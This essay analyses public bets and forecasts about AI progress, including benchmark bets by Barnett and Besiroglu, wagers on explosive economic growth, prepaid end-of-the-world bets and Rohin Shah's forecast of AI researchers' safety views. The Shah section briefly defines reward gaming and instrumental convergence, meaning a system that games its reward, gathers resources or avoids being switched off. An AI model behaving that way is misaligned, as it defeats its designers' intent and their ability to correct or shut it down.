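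In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, which averaged 86.4% on MMLU, and readers began saying that AI had reached the first milestone. Barnett answered that GPT-4 could easily have scored below 80% on a subject despite that average. Another reader cited a British plan to spend £900 million on a supercomputer, and Barnett explained that only spending on a single training run counted. He said he was considering paying early because he did not look forward to "years of people declaring victory early". He conceded on 16 March 2023, and Besiroglu followed on 23 December. AI had not clearly reached any of the seven milestones by either date.

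### What Barnett thought he had chosen badly

Before conceding, Barnett reviewed the list in a retrospective and found fault with six of the seven milestones. On MMLU, the trend pointed to over 90% within a few years, and random guessing already scores 25%. A reader thought he was now being too dismissive, since untrained people average about 35% and GPT-3 had scored about 45%. The computing power used in the largest training runs had been doubling every six months, and Barnett calculated that he would lose on that item if the trend lasted another three and a half years. That would be seven doublings, or a 128-fold increase, enough at constant prices to raise the cost of a run from $8 million to $1 billion.

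He was most embarrassed about MATH, because he had relied on other people's descriptions of it as a hard set of competition problems and downloaded it only after Minerva's result. He then estimated that about 80% of the problems could be solved with the right formula and no real insight. The previous record of 6.9% was also misleading. It was low mostly because nobody had tried a strong model, as the record came from a version of GPT-2, which was small and already old.

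The fault in APPS was that its tests were too weak. An incorrect program could pass all of them, as DeepMind had reported in its paper on the programming system AlphaCode. Barnett thought he had relied on Christiano's exaggerated view of how hard it is to win an olympiad gold medal. He had meant the driving milestone to represent human-level performance, but most people drive well over 100,000 miles in their lives, and he admitted that he had never worked out the numbers for a human driver. He still thought he had been right about the dishes.

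Anyone who opened the datasets or extended the trends in April 2022 could have seen most of these faults. Plotting a trend line and spending an afternoon reading the test questions would have been enough to find at least three of them.

### The score in January 2026

Both men had conceded by the first deadline, so nobody had to judge whether the milestones had been met, which would have been surprisingly hard.

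| Milestone | State on 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | Reached in July 2025 |
| MATH | Reached in 2024, unless the rule on leaked questions excludes it |
| APPS | The ability almost certainly existed, but the terms need a published score |
| $1 billion training run | Uncertain, because it depends on an estimate |
| MMLU, every subject | Not shown, and perhaps impossible |
| Dishes | Not reached |
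| Tesla | Not reached |

MMLU is the strangest case, since most people expected it to be the first milestone reached. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had experts check 100 questions in each subject. They found faults in 57% of the virology questions, and the answer key was wrong for 33%. A virologist who knew every answer would therefore score at most about 67%. The leading models of 2024 scored between 55% and 60% on all the virology questions, and between 86% and 93% on the sound ones. A model could score above 80% in virology only by reproducing the errors, most likely because it had memorised the key, which the terms of the bet treated as cheating. Models in 2024 also scored below 80% on the sound questions in some other subjects, where the best of the ten got 76% in college chemistry and 77% in professional law.

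The terms also accepted any "public document" reporting a score, without saying how to put the questions to the model. Scores can differ by several points depending on the method, which matters when the threshold is a single number. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, retested 25 models in a standard way. GPT-4 got 82.4% instead of the reported 86.4%, and some other scores differed by up to 5 points. Google's Gemini Ultra got 90% with an elaborate prompting method and 84% with the usual one.

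The problem with APPS was a lack of published results. Barnett had written in the comments on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* that one way he might still win was if people stopped publishing scores on the benchmarks he had chosen. AI companies largely moved to other programming tests. In a recorded conversation with Barnett in March 2025, Ege Erdil described models as among the best in the world at competitive programming, but a strict judge would still have asked for a score on APPS.

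The training run milestone required an estimate of the run's cost at the lowest price offered by Google, Amazon or Microsoft, and AI companies seldom publish enough to calculate this. The Tesla milestone required Tesla to release figures that included every mistake a human driver had stepped in to prevent. One reader had asked why it had to be Tesla, when another company might reach the milestone first.

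On an ordinary reading, Barnett and Besiroglu lost the 2026 bet in July 2025, when the olympiad gold was achieved in addition to the MATH milestone. That was more than two years after Barnett conceded and five months before the deadline. On a very strict reading, they might not have lost, because the terms excluded any result where test questions were in the training data, and MATH had been on the internet for years. One reader cited a paper as significant evidence of such contamination. Another was unconvinced, because the paper's method of changing the numbers in a problem can also make it harder, and because GPT and Claude models had done about as well on a newly written set of easier problems as on the old set. If a judge had excluded the MATH result, the gold medal might have been the only milestone met. When he conceded, Barnett wrote that if he did win, it would probably be on a technicality.

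In 2022 one commenter expected AI to reach all seven milestones by 2024, and another, who works with robots, leaned towards none by 2026. Both were badly wrong, but under the bet's terms the first would have won and the second would have lost, because two successes counted the same as seven. Barnett and Besiroglu could have learned more by publishing a probability for each milestone and scoring each one separately. They would have found that they were too pessimistic about mathematics and roughly right about dishes.

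### Whether short timelines had won

A commenter argued in 2023 that the bet had tested the idea of dangerous AI arriving within 3 to 7 years, that the idea had passed easily, and that Barnett should now accept it. Two years later another reader concluded that the retracted post had been right and its critics wrong.

Suppose that someone with short timelines would have given roughly a 95% chance that two milestones would be met by 2026. Barnett must have given this no more than about 50%, or he would not have offered even odds. The likelihood ratio is then at least 1.9. A ratio of 1.9, or about one bit of evidence, would raise a 30% belief in short timelines to 45%. But this calculation uses Barnett's careless version of the long view. If a careful person with long timelines would have said 80% after reading the MATH problems, the ratio is 1.2 and the 30% rises only to 34%. The result is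 therefore strong evidence against Barnett's judgement of benchmarks, but much weaker evidence against the belief that transformative AI is decades away.

The post's claim is also hard to prove right, because its window runs until April 2029, it included no test for "extremely dangerous", and its probability was only a little over 30%.

Barnett thought the benchmarks had been easier than they looked, and that AI could do well on them long before it transformed the world. This could be an excuse, since anyone who loses a bet on a benchmark can say afterwards that the benchmark was poor. But when he took the bets in April 2022, he wrote that he saw a huge gap between good benchmark scores and a large effect on the economy. He also said it would be baffling for AGI to be close while AI still failed at all seven tasks. Failure on all seven would have been good evidence against AGI being near,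 but success on a few was always going to be weaker evidence for it.

Even the first half of the argument was open to challenge. The retracted post's author thought AI might become dangerous through software engineering alone, without being able to drive or handle objects. If so, the two physical milestones were useless as a test.

A commenter on the other side of the dispute raised a harder objection for Barnett. The commenter argued that if existing models could already solve many MATH problems and nobody had noticed, then AI in 2022 was more capable than Barnett had believed when he bet, so he should shorten his timelines. Barnett answered that he had always thought models could handle simple problems. The commenter proposed replacing MATH with something harder and betting again. Barnett declined, admitting that he had been careless the first time and did not want to research a replacement,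 so his reading had no test of its own.

Some evidence from 2026 supports each side. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI completes much shorter tasks in real research work than benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is growing. In February, Epoch AI published one writer's estimate that AI had only a 10% chance of being able to move an article, including its footnotes, from Google Docs to the web by the end of the year. Both fit Barnett's view. On the other side, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* nearly doubles its author's probability that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%. And in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo lowered the benchmark result he thinks an Automated Coder would need, from 80% success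 on tasks that take a person three years to 80% success on tasks that take one year, because a new model had impressed him so much. Using a model therefore sometimes persuades people that a benchmark understates its abilities.

### How far the two men moved

Barnett explained his new position in December 2022 in *Updating my AI timelines*. His median for the arrival of transformative AI was now 2047, and he thought the most likely time was around 2035. He defined its arrival as the first year in which world output grows by more than 30%, or an event of similar importance. His main reasons, none of which was a milestone from the bet, were that ChatGPT's ability to reason had impressed him, that a forecasting model he had built gave 2037, and that he now expected larger training budgets and shorter delays from regulation. He had also noticed almost everybody else moving in the same direction.

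He later separated two meanings of AGI. If it meant scoring very highly on college exams, his median had moved from about 2030 to 2025. If it meant radically transforming the human condition, it had moved from about 2070 to 2047. The second shift is larger in years, but the new median is still much later than the window of 2025 to 2029.

In the conversation of March 2025, Barnett thought he might have the shortest timelines at Epoch AI. He expected economic growth above 5% in 10 to 15 years, and above 30% in about 20 years or slightly more. The second forecast had hardly changed since 2022, despite the progress in between. A month later, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Besiroglu and Erdil when AI would be able to do literally everything a remote worker does. Erdil said around 2045, and Besiroglu said perhaps five years sooner. Besiroglu had paid up on the bet but still did not share his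 opponents' view. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) names him as an exception among forecasters, most of whom shortened their timelines between 2023 and 2025.

### What early concession replaces

Conceding cost the two men little. Compared with waiting, conceding an even $500 bet with a chance *q* of winning gives up $1,000 × *q* on average. For the 2030 bet, where they stood to win $1,500, the figure is $2,000 × *q*. A February 2025 copy of the Manifold market shows them with an 8% chance of winning the first bet and a 2% chance of winning the second, so conceding gave up $80 and $40 on average. It also ended a dispute that would have come up again with every new model, and the winners got their money years early. One winner planned to spend it on equipment for AI safety research.

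A concession is also fairly credible, and deserves much less suspicion than an early claim of victory, because it goes against the bettor's interest.

A concession is one person's forecast of the result on a particular day. In 2023 the commenter who urged Barnett to accept short timelines treated his early payment as though the milestones had already been met, and took its speed as further evidence. The payment showed only that Barnett expected to lose and disliked waiting. His forecast was good, but he could not have known in March 2023 that MMLU's answer key would block the milestone readers were already celebrating, or that the outcome might depend on an olympiad two years later.

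Bettors can get most of the benefits and still test the predictions if the loser pays early and a judge rules on every milestone at the deadline. One of the winners came close to proposing this when he accepted the money but reserved the right to return it if the world turned out unexpectedly well.

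## Setting odds and stakes: bets on economic change

Barnett had said from the start that AI might do well on benchmarks long before it had much effect on the economy. People who think this can bet on the economy instead. Official statistics suit such bets because agencies with no stake in the outcome publish them on a schedule. The writer Freddie deBoer chose them for a bet because he considers them more or less objective. Arnold Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, quotes his complaint that terms like AGI "let people move the goalposts endlessly".

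The main disadvantage is delay, because companies have to adopt AI before it can affect national output. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* points out that after personal computers had become invaluable for most jobs, about 20 years passed before most jobs used them. The essay uses 10 years as a cautious median for the same delay with AGI. So someone who expects AGI in 2030 and slow adoption may forecast the same output for 2033 as someone who expects no AGI at all, and a bet on that figure wouldn't settle their disagreement. Output, wages and employment also change for reasons unrelated to AI.

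### Fifteen per cent in a year

In August 2026 the economist Benjamin Moll proposed a bet on explosive growth, and five people, including Moll, agreed terms on X within two days. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets them out. One side wins if US real GDP per head, which is output per person after inflation, grows by at least 15% within a year at any time up to the end of 2033. Growth of about 2% is normal. The bet is really three separate bets between pairs of people:

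| Expects explosive growth | Stake | Doubts it | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

In each pair, the doubter risks $4 for every $1 the other side risks, so the break-even probability is 10/(10 + 40) = 20%. All amounts rise with US consumer prices between August 2026 and the day the bet settles.

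The growth rule compares output per head in each quarter with the highest quarter on record as of one year earlier. Suppose output per head stands at 100, falls to 85 in a slump, and returns to 100 a year later. That is growth of almost 18% on the year before, but it doesn't count because output per head is no higher than its previous peak. Moll posted this clause the day after his first proposal. MacAskill, a philosopher, posted another clause, which counts only humans as heads. Without it, his side would be less likely to win if statisticians included AI systems in the population, because output per head would fall.

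The bet settles as soon as the US Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes a qualifying figure. If none has appeared when the Bureau first publishes its estimate for the last quarter of 2033, the doubters win. If a quarter's figure falls between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors will wait for the Bureau's third estimate for that quarter, and later revisions won't reopen the bet. A neutral arbiter will rule if there is a dispute or the Bureau drops the series, but the bettors have not yet chosen one. They would probably find it easier to agree on an arbiter now, while nobody knows which side a dispute would favour.

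These terms are much more precise than most of those in the earlier sections, but they require extremely fast growth for MacAskill's side to win. If output per head grew by 10% a year for seven years, it would almost double, which would be astonishing, and MacAskill's side would still lose. A win for Moll would therefore be good evidence against an explosion but rather poor evidence that AI had left the economy much as it was. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) judged that both sides were sincere and leaned towards Moll.

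### Seventeen conditions at once

DeBoer made his offer six months earlier, in February 2026. He explains in *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects* that he was tired of repeating his arguments and wanted to challenge Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten. He offered to bet $5,000 that the US economy would still be "normal" on 14 February 2029. He would lose if any one of his 17 conditions failed. He seems to have meant even odds.

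Manifold's *Will the US economy still be "normal"* has a separate play-money price for each condition. Changes in the table are from February 2026.

| Condition | Price of yes |
|---|---|
| The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, is below 0.60 | 92% |
| The median real wage in computing and mathematical jobs is down by no more than 60% | 92% |
| The five largest companies make up no more than 65% of the S&P 500 share index | 91% |
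| Inflation has averaged between −2% and 18% a year | 89% |
| Unemployment is no higher than 18% | 89% |
| Median household income is down by no more than 40% relative to the mean | 89% |
| The median profit margin of the 500 largest companies is between 2% and 35% | 88% |
| At least 68% of people aged 25 to 54 are in the labour force | 87% |
| The S&P 500 is no more than 60% down or 225% up | 87% |
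| Employment in professional and business services is down by no more than 35% | 87% |
| The richest 0.1% hold less than 30% of wealth | 87% |
| Graduates earn at least 30% more than people who finished only high school | 87% |
| Real GDP is no more than 30% down or 35% up | 86% |
| Employment of software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers is down by no more than 45% | 85% |
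| The top 1% receive less than 35% of income | 85% |
| Productivity has grown by no more than 8% in any year or 20% in three | 78% |
| No occupational category has lost half its jobs | 71% |

Most of these limits look absurdly generous to deBoer, but seventeen safe conditions can make an unsafe bet. If each has a 97% chance of holding and they are independent, the chance that they all hold is

0.97¹⁷ ≈ 60%.

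Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* also stood at 60%. That doesn't mean traders put each condition at 97%, since the separate prices are all lower. Multiplied together, those prices give only 8%. The 60% makes sense only if traders expect the conditions to hold or fail together, as they would if AI either transformed the economy or didn't. The chance that all 17 hold can't be higher than the chance that the weakest one does, which is 71%, and 60% is not far below it. (These are thin markets that run for years, and their prices may not be very accurate.)

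The condition about job categories is the weakest and the worst written. The Bureau of Labor Statistics sorts jobs into a couple of dozen major groups and hundreds of detailed occupations, and deBoer did not say which he meant by "category". One trader thought deBoer could lose on interpreters and translators alone. Kling imagined a small occupation shrinking from 200,000 jobs to 100,000. In *zeshen's Shortform*, zeshen backed deBoer on everything except this condition. The market's prices give deBoer a 40% chance of losing, and 29 of those 40 percentage points involve this condition failing. He could lose the bet because of a collapse in translation work, even though that would hardly contradict his view that the economy would stay normal.

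The other limits are too wide. DeBoer would still win with unemployment at 17%, or if output grew by almost a third in three years, provided productivity stayed within its own limit. In a comment on Kling's post, he defended the 18% limit on unemployment by noting that the rate had reached 15% only five years earlier for reasons unrelated to AI. He said he had found it hard to set limits that a different kind of catastrophe would not breach. Bets on economic statistics generally have this problem, because limits wide enough to keep a pandemic from deciding a bet about AI also allow changes that both sides would call dramatic.

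Alexander did not accept. In a reply quoted in Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* (2026), he put his median date for AGI in the early 2030s and said such large economic effects might take a few more years. He added, "If you want to make the same bet for 2036, I'm game." TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026) reports that deBoer saw this as a retreat from an extravagant claim to a safer one, and that the bet remained unsettled on 18 February; no agreement seems to have followed.

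It is unfair to accuse Alexander of retreating if his dates are sincere, because they mean he too should expect a fairly normal economy in 2029. Kling, who thinks deBoer is wrong about AI, still gave him about a 60% chance of winning over three years, leaving aside the condition on categories, but expected many or all of the limits to be breached within six or eight years. So deBoer offered a bet on a period about which he and his opponents partly agree.

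But "the same bet for 2036" would have needed new limits, because Alexander could have won under the old ones in an ordinary economy. Over ten years, growth of just over 3% a year takes GDP past deBoer's limit of 35%, and growth of under 2% a year takes productivity past 20%. A good decade for shares could breach the limit on the S&P 500.

### Feast or famine

The economist Bryan Caplan and Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, chose a much later date and a looser measure. Karnofsky expects AI to change the world economy dramatically but isn't sure whether for better or worse. Under the terms in Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in at least one year by the end of 2044, real world output is plausibly at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Both sums rise with consumer prices.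 The bet breaks even if Karnofsky's chance of winning is 1/6, or about 17%.

Fourfold growth in 20 years requires average growth of 7.2% a year. Karnofsky believes his side of the bet would have lost in every earlier 20-year period. With sustained growth of 8%, Karnofsky would win his bet but MacAskill would lose his bet with Moll. The results would be reversed if the economy grew 15% in a single year and then stagnated.

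Caplan and Karnofsky also gave up the main advantage of official statistics, because their bet depends on what world output "conceptually" is, whatever the official figure says. If AI systems were building vast amounts of machinery in space for their own purposes, statisticians might leave it out, but Caplan has promised to count it. This brings the bet closer to what Karnofsky means by things getting "extremely crazy", but it also requires a judge, who is Caplan himself. The wording compensates for this a little, since Karnofsky only needs Caplan to find his condition plausible. If either man dies or becomes incapacitated before the bet resolves, nobody pays, but one of three backup adjudicators Caplan has named will still declare a winner.

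### A crash that was never close

Other people have bet on the AI industry shrinking. Remmelt and Abramovitch (2025), in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, staked $5,000 against $25,000. Remmelt would win the larger sum if the market crashed by the end of 2026, which again gives a break-even probability of about 17%. He put his chance at roughly a quarter, and Marcus Abramovitch, a trader and forecaster, put it at about 4%. A crash meant that at least two of three things happened:

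| Company | Would count towards a crash | Revenue since then |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Less than $1.6 billion in 2025 or in 2026 | $13.1 billion in 2025 |
| Anthropic | Less than $400 million in 2025 or in 2026 | An annual rate of $1 billion in January 2025 and $14 billion in February 2026 |
| Nvidia | Less than $8.5 billion from data centres in any quarter | Cannot decide the bet alone |

In early 2026, a reader collected these figures in the comments on *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*. The reader calculated that both AI companies had already earned enough in January and February to pass their thresholds for the whole year, so nothing that happened later in 2026 could count as a crash under the bet's terms. Abramovitch agreed and asked for payment. Anthropic's annualized revenue that February was 35 times its threshold.

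Remmelt had by then lowered his own estimate to one in eight, below his break-even point, and said he would honour the bet. The crash he thought most likely was a collapse in investment, probably by 2029, while customers kept paying for their subscriptions. The bet did not cover this, because its terms counted only the companies' revenue, which was public and could be checked. For him to win, OpenAI's revenue would have had to fall by 88% from its 2025 level. The outcome is good evidence that AI companies' customers did not leave, which Remmelt had only half expected them to do, but it is little evidence about whether investors will.

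### What the winnings are worth

A bettor's break-even probability matches their actual belief only if a dollar is worth the same to them whichever way the bet goes, which is often not the case in bets on AI. If explosive growth arrives, MacAskill may already be much richer, or goods may be so plentiful that an extra $40,000 hardly matters. Indexing the stakes to consumer prices corrects for what a dollar buys but not for how much the winner needs it. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, as economists often assume, a dollar is worth a quarter as much to someone who has become four times richer.

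Suppose a bettor risks *a* to win *b*, and the winnings keep a fraction *k* of their present value. The bet is worth taking if *pkb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*a*, or

*p* > *a* / (*a* + *kb*).

At Moll's odds, with *k* = 1/4, the break-even probability is 1/(1 + ¼ × 4) = 50%. Someone who gives explosive growth a 40% chance should therefore turn down the bet, even though it appears to need only a 20% chance to break even. To lower the break-even probability to 20%, the doubters would have to offer 16 to 1. If money is worthless in the world where the bettor wins, *k* is zero and no odds justify the bet.

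The distortion also affects people who doubt that explosive growth will happen. If Moll would also be four times richer after explosive growth, losing $40,000 then would hurt him only as much as losing $10,000 today. He would therefore benefit on average from the bet at any probability of explosive growth below 50%, so even someone who thought it 45% likely could reasonably take his side. An onlooker who sees the two sides bet at 4 to 1 can't safely conclude that one puts the probability above 20% and the other below it.

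Karnofsky's case is more complicated because he can win in two ways. If world output quadruples and his winnings keep a quarter of their value, he needs a 44% chance of winning to break even, instead of 17%. If output halves, $5,000 might be worth more to him than it is now, or he might have nowhere to spend it.

If MacAskill wins, Moll will give the $40,000 to a charity of MacAskill's choice that works on AI safety or similar risks. The donation could be especially useful during an explosion in growth, or it could come too late to matter. We don't know which MacAskill expects.

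Money can also be worth more to a bettor in the world where they win. Remmelt treated the crash bet as a hedge, planning to give the winnings to someone who would organise communities against AI companies while the companies were weak. If a dollar would do twice as much good after a crash, *k* is 2 and his break-even probability falls from 17% to 9%. Likewise, a translator who fears being replaced by AI might sensibly bet on mass unemployment without thinking it likely, much as people insure their houses without expecting a fire.

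### Shares, escrow and trust

Many people who expect rapid progress in AI have already invested on that basis. The economist Tyler Cowen has challenged those who worry about AI risk to turn their fears into investment forecasts. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Yglesias (2026) replies that the investment advice he has received from such people was mostly optimistic, such as buying Nvidia shares or taking a job at Anthropic and being paid partly in stock. Some of them recommend options that pay off if the whole stock market rises sharply. They believe that AI will become transformative and that this might lead to extinction, but only the first belief helps an investor much.

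Someone with a portfolio like that will be rich if growth explodes, so they have little reason to add a bet that also pays in that case. They might even benefit from taking Moll's side, to have some extra money if AI disappoints. Refusing to bet on fast growth is therefore weak evidence that someone doubts it will happen.

Bettors also lose the use of any money they hand over at the start. The Long Bets register holds both stakes until the end. It accepts only even odds, so it could not have taken Moll's bet. In *Long Term Bets*, jefftk calculated that the foundation's share of the investment income comes to 41% of the final sum over 30 years, assuming 2% inflation and a 4% real return. He suggested that a trusted friend could invest the stakes instead and give everything to the winner's charity.

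The five people in Moll's bet set no money aside, so they don't lose returns on their stakes while they wait for the result. This matters most to Ho, who is risking $200,000 to win $50,000. At a 4% real return, $200,000 earns about $67,000 by early 2034. If Ho had put the money in an account that only kept up with inflation, he would have given up more in returns than he could win from the bet.

Without a deposit, though, the winner depends on the loser's honesty and solvency. Under the terms, the bet is "an honor commitment backed by reputation", so Albanie and Cohen must trust Ho to pay $200,000, plus inflation, up to seven years from now, in an economy that has just changed radically. If they think there is an 80% chance that he would pay, their break-even probability rises from 20% to 24%. If they also expect the winnings to keep only a quarter of their value, it rises to 56%.

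The size of a stake is a poor guide to how sure the bettor is. When Remmelt and Marcus announced their bet, a reader asked what $5,000 against $25,000 achieved that $50 against $250 would not. The answer was that larger sums make people at least a little more serious. The reader replied that the stake should be measured against the bettor's income, since a sum trivial to a rich trader may be several months' rent to a student. Remmelt agreed and said his own income was not high.

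### Paying the pessimist first

The usual solution to the problem of worthless winnings is to pay them in advance. In 2017 Caplan made such a bet with Yudkowsky on the end of the world. As Caplan (2026) explains in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, the optimist pays the pessimist at the start. The pessimist can spend the money before the world ends, but has to repay it and more if the world doesn't end. Yudkowsky will owe Caplan twice what he received, adjusted for inflation, if biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth" on 1 January 2030.

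Nobody else took Caplan's offer for nine years. In 2026 Greg Colbourn accepted $250, and he will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, on the same date. If he values a dollar today as much as a dollar in 2030, he expects to gain only if 250 is greater than (1 − *p*) × 500, where *p* is the probability he gives to the world ending by then. This requires *p* to be above 50%.

Caplan pointed out that his new bet with Colbourn is a much better deal for him, since he doubles his money in under four years instead of twelve. If the bets are treated as loans, Yudkowsky pays about 6% a year above inflation, and Colbourn pays at least 19%.

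Seeing the bet as a loan also shows what is wrong with the remedy. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* records a larger bet on similar terms. Colbourn received €10,000 from a man called Vasco and must pay back double, plus inflation, in under four years. In its comments, Zach argued that this was a mistake by Colbourn's own standards. Colbourn could instead borrow €10,000 from a bank, give it to the campaign group PauseAI, and pay back about €15,000. He wouldn't have to repay the bank either if the world ended. Compared with the loan, the bet costs him at least €5,000 more if the world survives and leaves him no better off if it doesn't.

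Anyone who can borrow at ordinary rates should prefer a loan to the bet, whether they put the chance of doom at 5% or 95%. A prepaid bet on the end of the world therefore makes financial sense only for a pessimist who can't get a cheaper loan, and it is evidence of their beliefs only in that case. Colbourn may have thought a public bet was worth the extra cost to show that he meant what he said.

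Caplan thinks pessimists would obviously borrow massively to enjoy the final years if they took their own view seriously, and he has never met one who claimed to be doing so. That may be true of somebody nearly certain that the world will end by 2030. But a person who puts the chance at 20% would expect to repay $400 on average for Caplan's $250, and is right to decline the bet. Many pessimists also hope to prevent the catastrophe, and would not want to be bankrupt if they succeeded.

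Payment in advance also moves the risk of not being paid from the pessimist to the optimist. A debtor who expects the world to end has little reason to save for the repayment, and Zach thought Vasco should worry about this if Colbourn had no other way of raising €10,000. The large repayment gives the optimist some protection. Caplan could have turned his $250 into about $290 by investing it at 4%, so the bet beats investing on average if his chance of being repaid is above about 58%.

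The method could work better for bets on growth, where money keeps some of its value. Moll could give MacAskill's charity $40,000 today, and MacAskill could return $50,000 plus interest in 2034 if growth had not exploded. The odds would still be 4 to 1, but the break-even probability would be 20% again because the charity could spend the money now, at its full value. If MacAskill could borrow the $40,000 and donate it instead, the break-even probability would go back to 50%, because the bet's only advantage over the loan would be to spare him a repayment, in a boom, in dollars that had lost value. Moll would have to lend $40,000 without security for over seven years, and Ho would have to lend $200,000.

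## Predicting what scientists will believe

Anyone who predicts what scientists will believe also has to invent a way to measure it, because no office publishes those beliefs the way a statistics office will publish the growth figures that settle Moll's bet. In July 2020, Rohin Shah, then an AI safety researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, tried to do this by asking when a majority of AGI researchers would agree with safety concerns. The research organisation Ought ran a competition around his question.

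### Shah's question

Shah thought that nobody would act on a risk from AI unless prestigious researchers believed in it. A company will pay for a safer technique only if the people in charge think it is necessary, and they get their opinions from the company's senior researchers. A government will probably defer to eminent experts. Convincing the researchers who work towards AGI might be enough, since a company that knows it can build AGI will ignore people who say it can't.

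The question imagines Shah talking every year to 2,000 people, namely the 1,000 best-paid AI researchers in industry and the 1,000 most cited in academia. He doesn't explain safety to them, but only finds out what they already think. He then answers yes or no to three questions about each person:

1. Is their work related to AGI? (Work on AGI safety counts.)
2. Do they broadly understand the safety community's main concerns?
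3. Do they agree that at least one concern is still unsolved, and that we should not build superintelligent AGI until we solve it?

He divides the number of people with three yeses by the number with a yes to the first question. The forecast is for when this fraction will reach one half. Someone who has never heard of the concerns counts against the majority, just like someone who has studied them and disagrees.

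For the second test, in 2020 Shah would have looked for an understanding of three ideas. The first is reward gaming, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. The second is instrumental convergence, the argument that almost any goal gives a system reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off. The third is that machines have difficulty learning what people value.

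Shah spent about half an hour on his first forecast. He expected AI to reason at roughly human level in about 20 years, with "warning shots" (events that make people take safety more seriously) a few years before that. He then expected concern to spread from influential researchers to the rest within 1 to 10 years, because he had seen ideas spread quickly in the field before, as when worries about biased algorithms became mainstream. His median estimate for when a majority of researchers would share the concern, if a majority ever did, was therefore about 20 years.

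He also listed reasons why the majority might not form. He gave 10% to no significant warning shot occurring before superintelligence, and 15% to researchers not changing their minds or taking a very long time to. He gave another 10% to AGI or the warning shots coming after 2100, or the safety community disappearing before then. These add up to the 35% he put on "after 2100 or never". He put another 35% on the next 20 years and 30% on the years between then and 2100. He gave only 0.1% to the majority existing already. Because his forecast includes the cases where the majority never forms, his probability that it has formed doesn't pass 50% until well after 2040.

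### What changed his mind

Ought offered $200 for the best prediction of Shah's forecast after he had read everyone's comments, and another $200, by a weighted draw, for a comment that had changed his thinking. The hope was that Shah could usually skip the detailed reading and adopt the crowd's prediction of his conclusion. The entrants were therefore predicting a researcher's beliefs too, and their predictions were easy to check because Shah published his updated forecast. Ethan Perez won with an entry that changed Shah's earlier forecast only modestly. Perez lowered the probability of "after 2100 or never" by less than the other entrants did, although Shah actually raised it.

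| When the majority forms | Shah's first forecast | After the comments |
|---|---|---|
| It already exists | 0.1% | 3% |
| Later, but by 2100 | About 65% | 57% |
| After 2100 or never | 35% | 40% |

Most of the rise in Shah's estimate from 0.1% to 3% corrected a slip. When a commenter called 0.1% overconfident, Shah agreed and said he had thought he meant 1%. Going from 1% to 3% is an update of only 1.6 bits, compared with about five bits for going from 0.1% to 3%.

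The rest came from several small considerations. Two commenters, who dealt with more AGI researchers than Shah did, thought most of those researchers might already understand the problems. Another thought prominent researchers had a reason to read up on AI safety because people keep asking them about it. Someone else said younger researchers seemed more concerned, which Shah hadn't considered. In the other direction, an Ought employee gave 60% to "after 2100 or never", largely because they saw a 50% chance that some global catastrophe would end the discussion first. Shah put that chance nearer 10%, but he moved some probability to the late end.

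Older surveys hardly changed Shah's mind. In one, 36% of 72 people at AGI workshops expected human-level AI to be bad or extremely bad for humanity. He replied that many people think we should be careful with any important technology, and will say that AGI might be bad without much idea why.

One commenter suggested Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of a first success from a run of failures. If something hasn't happened in *n* years, the rule gives it a chance of

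*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

of happening in the next *m*. Counting from the Dartmouth conference of 1956, where AI research arguably began, the chance of a majority within 20 years is 20/85, or 24%. Shah answered that one could just as well count from 2014, when the book *Superintelligence* made what he considered the first real attempt to reach AI researchers. That gives 20/27, or 74%. His own 35% lies between the two, and the rule can't tell us which starting date is right.

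### Four disputes about the terms

One entrant went through the 20 most cited AI researchers and guessed that about nine passed the first two tests, and that seven of those nine would pass the third. Seven out of nine is 78%, so the entrant gave a 65% chance that the threshold would be met within a couple of years. The entrant then realized that the denominator should be everyone who passes the *first* test, whether or not they understand the concerns. If all 20 do AGI-related work, the fraction is 7/20, or 35%.

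Multiplying the share of AGI researchers who understand the concerns by the share of those who agree gives the fraction who do both, here 45% × 78% = 35%. Even if 80% of those who understand agree, at least 62.5% of researchers must understand before a majority does both. Shah and several commenters concluded that the main obstacle was getting researchers to understand the concerns.

The answer also depends on whose work counts as AGI-related. If only 14 of the entrant's 20 researchers qualify, the seven who answer yes are exactly half. Perez said that many scientists in reinforcement learning, where systems learn by trial and error from rewards, accepted safety concerns, while researchers in language processing barely knew of them. He looked through the 100 most cited language researchers and recognised one who was probably sympathetic. Shah, who counted language research as AGI-related,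 said Perez had raised an important point that he had missed. It made him think a majority was less likely in the next 5 to 10 years.

The third dispute was over what "build superintelligent AGI" means. A commenter pointed out that the phrase could cover anything from basic theory to the last stage of training a working system. Hardly any researchers would agree to stop working on theory, since that would mean admitting they were already being irresponsible, but well over half might agree not to complete the last stage of training. Shah said he meant the last stage. That makes the third test fairly easy to pass, because researchers who believe that stage is far off can agree to solve the problems first and still carry on working.

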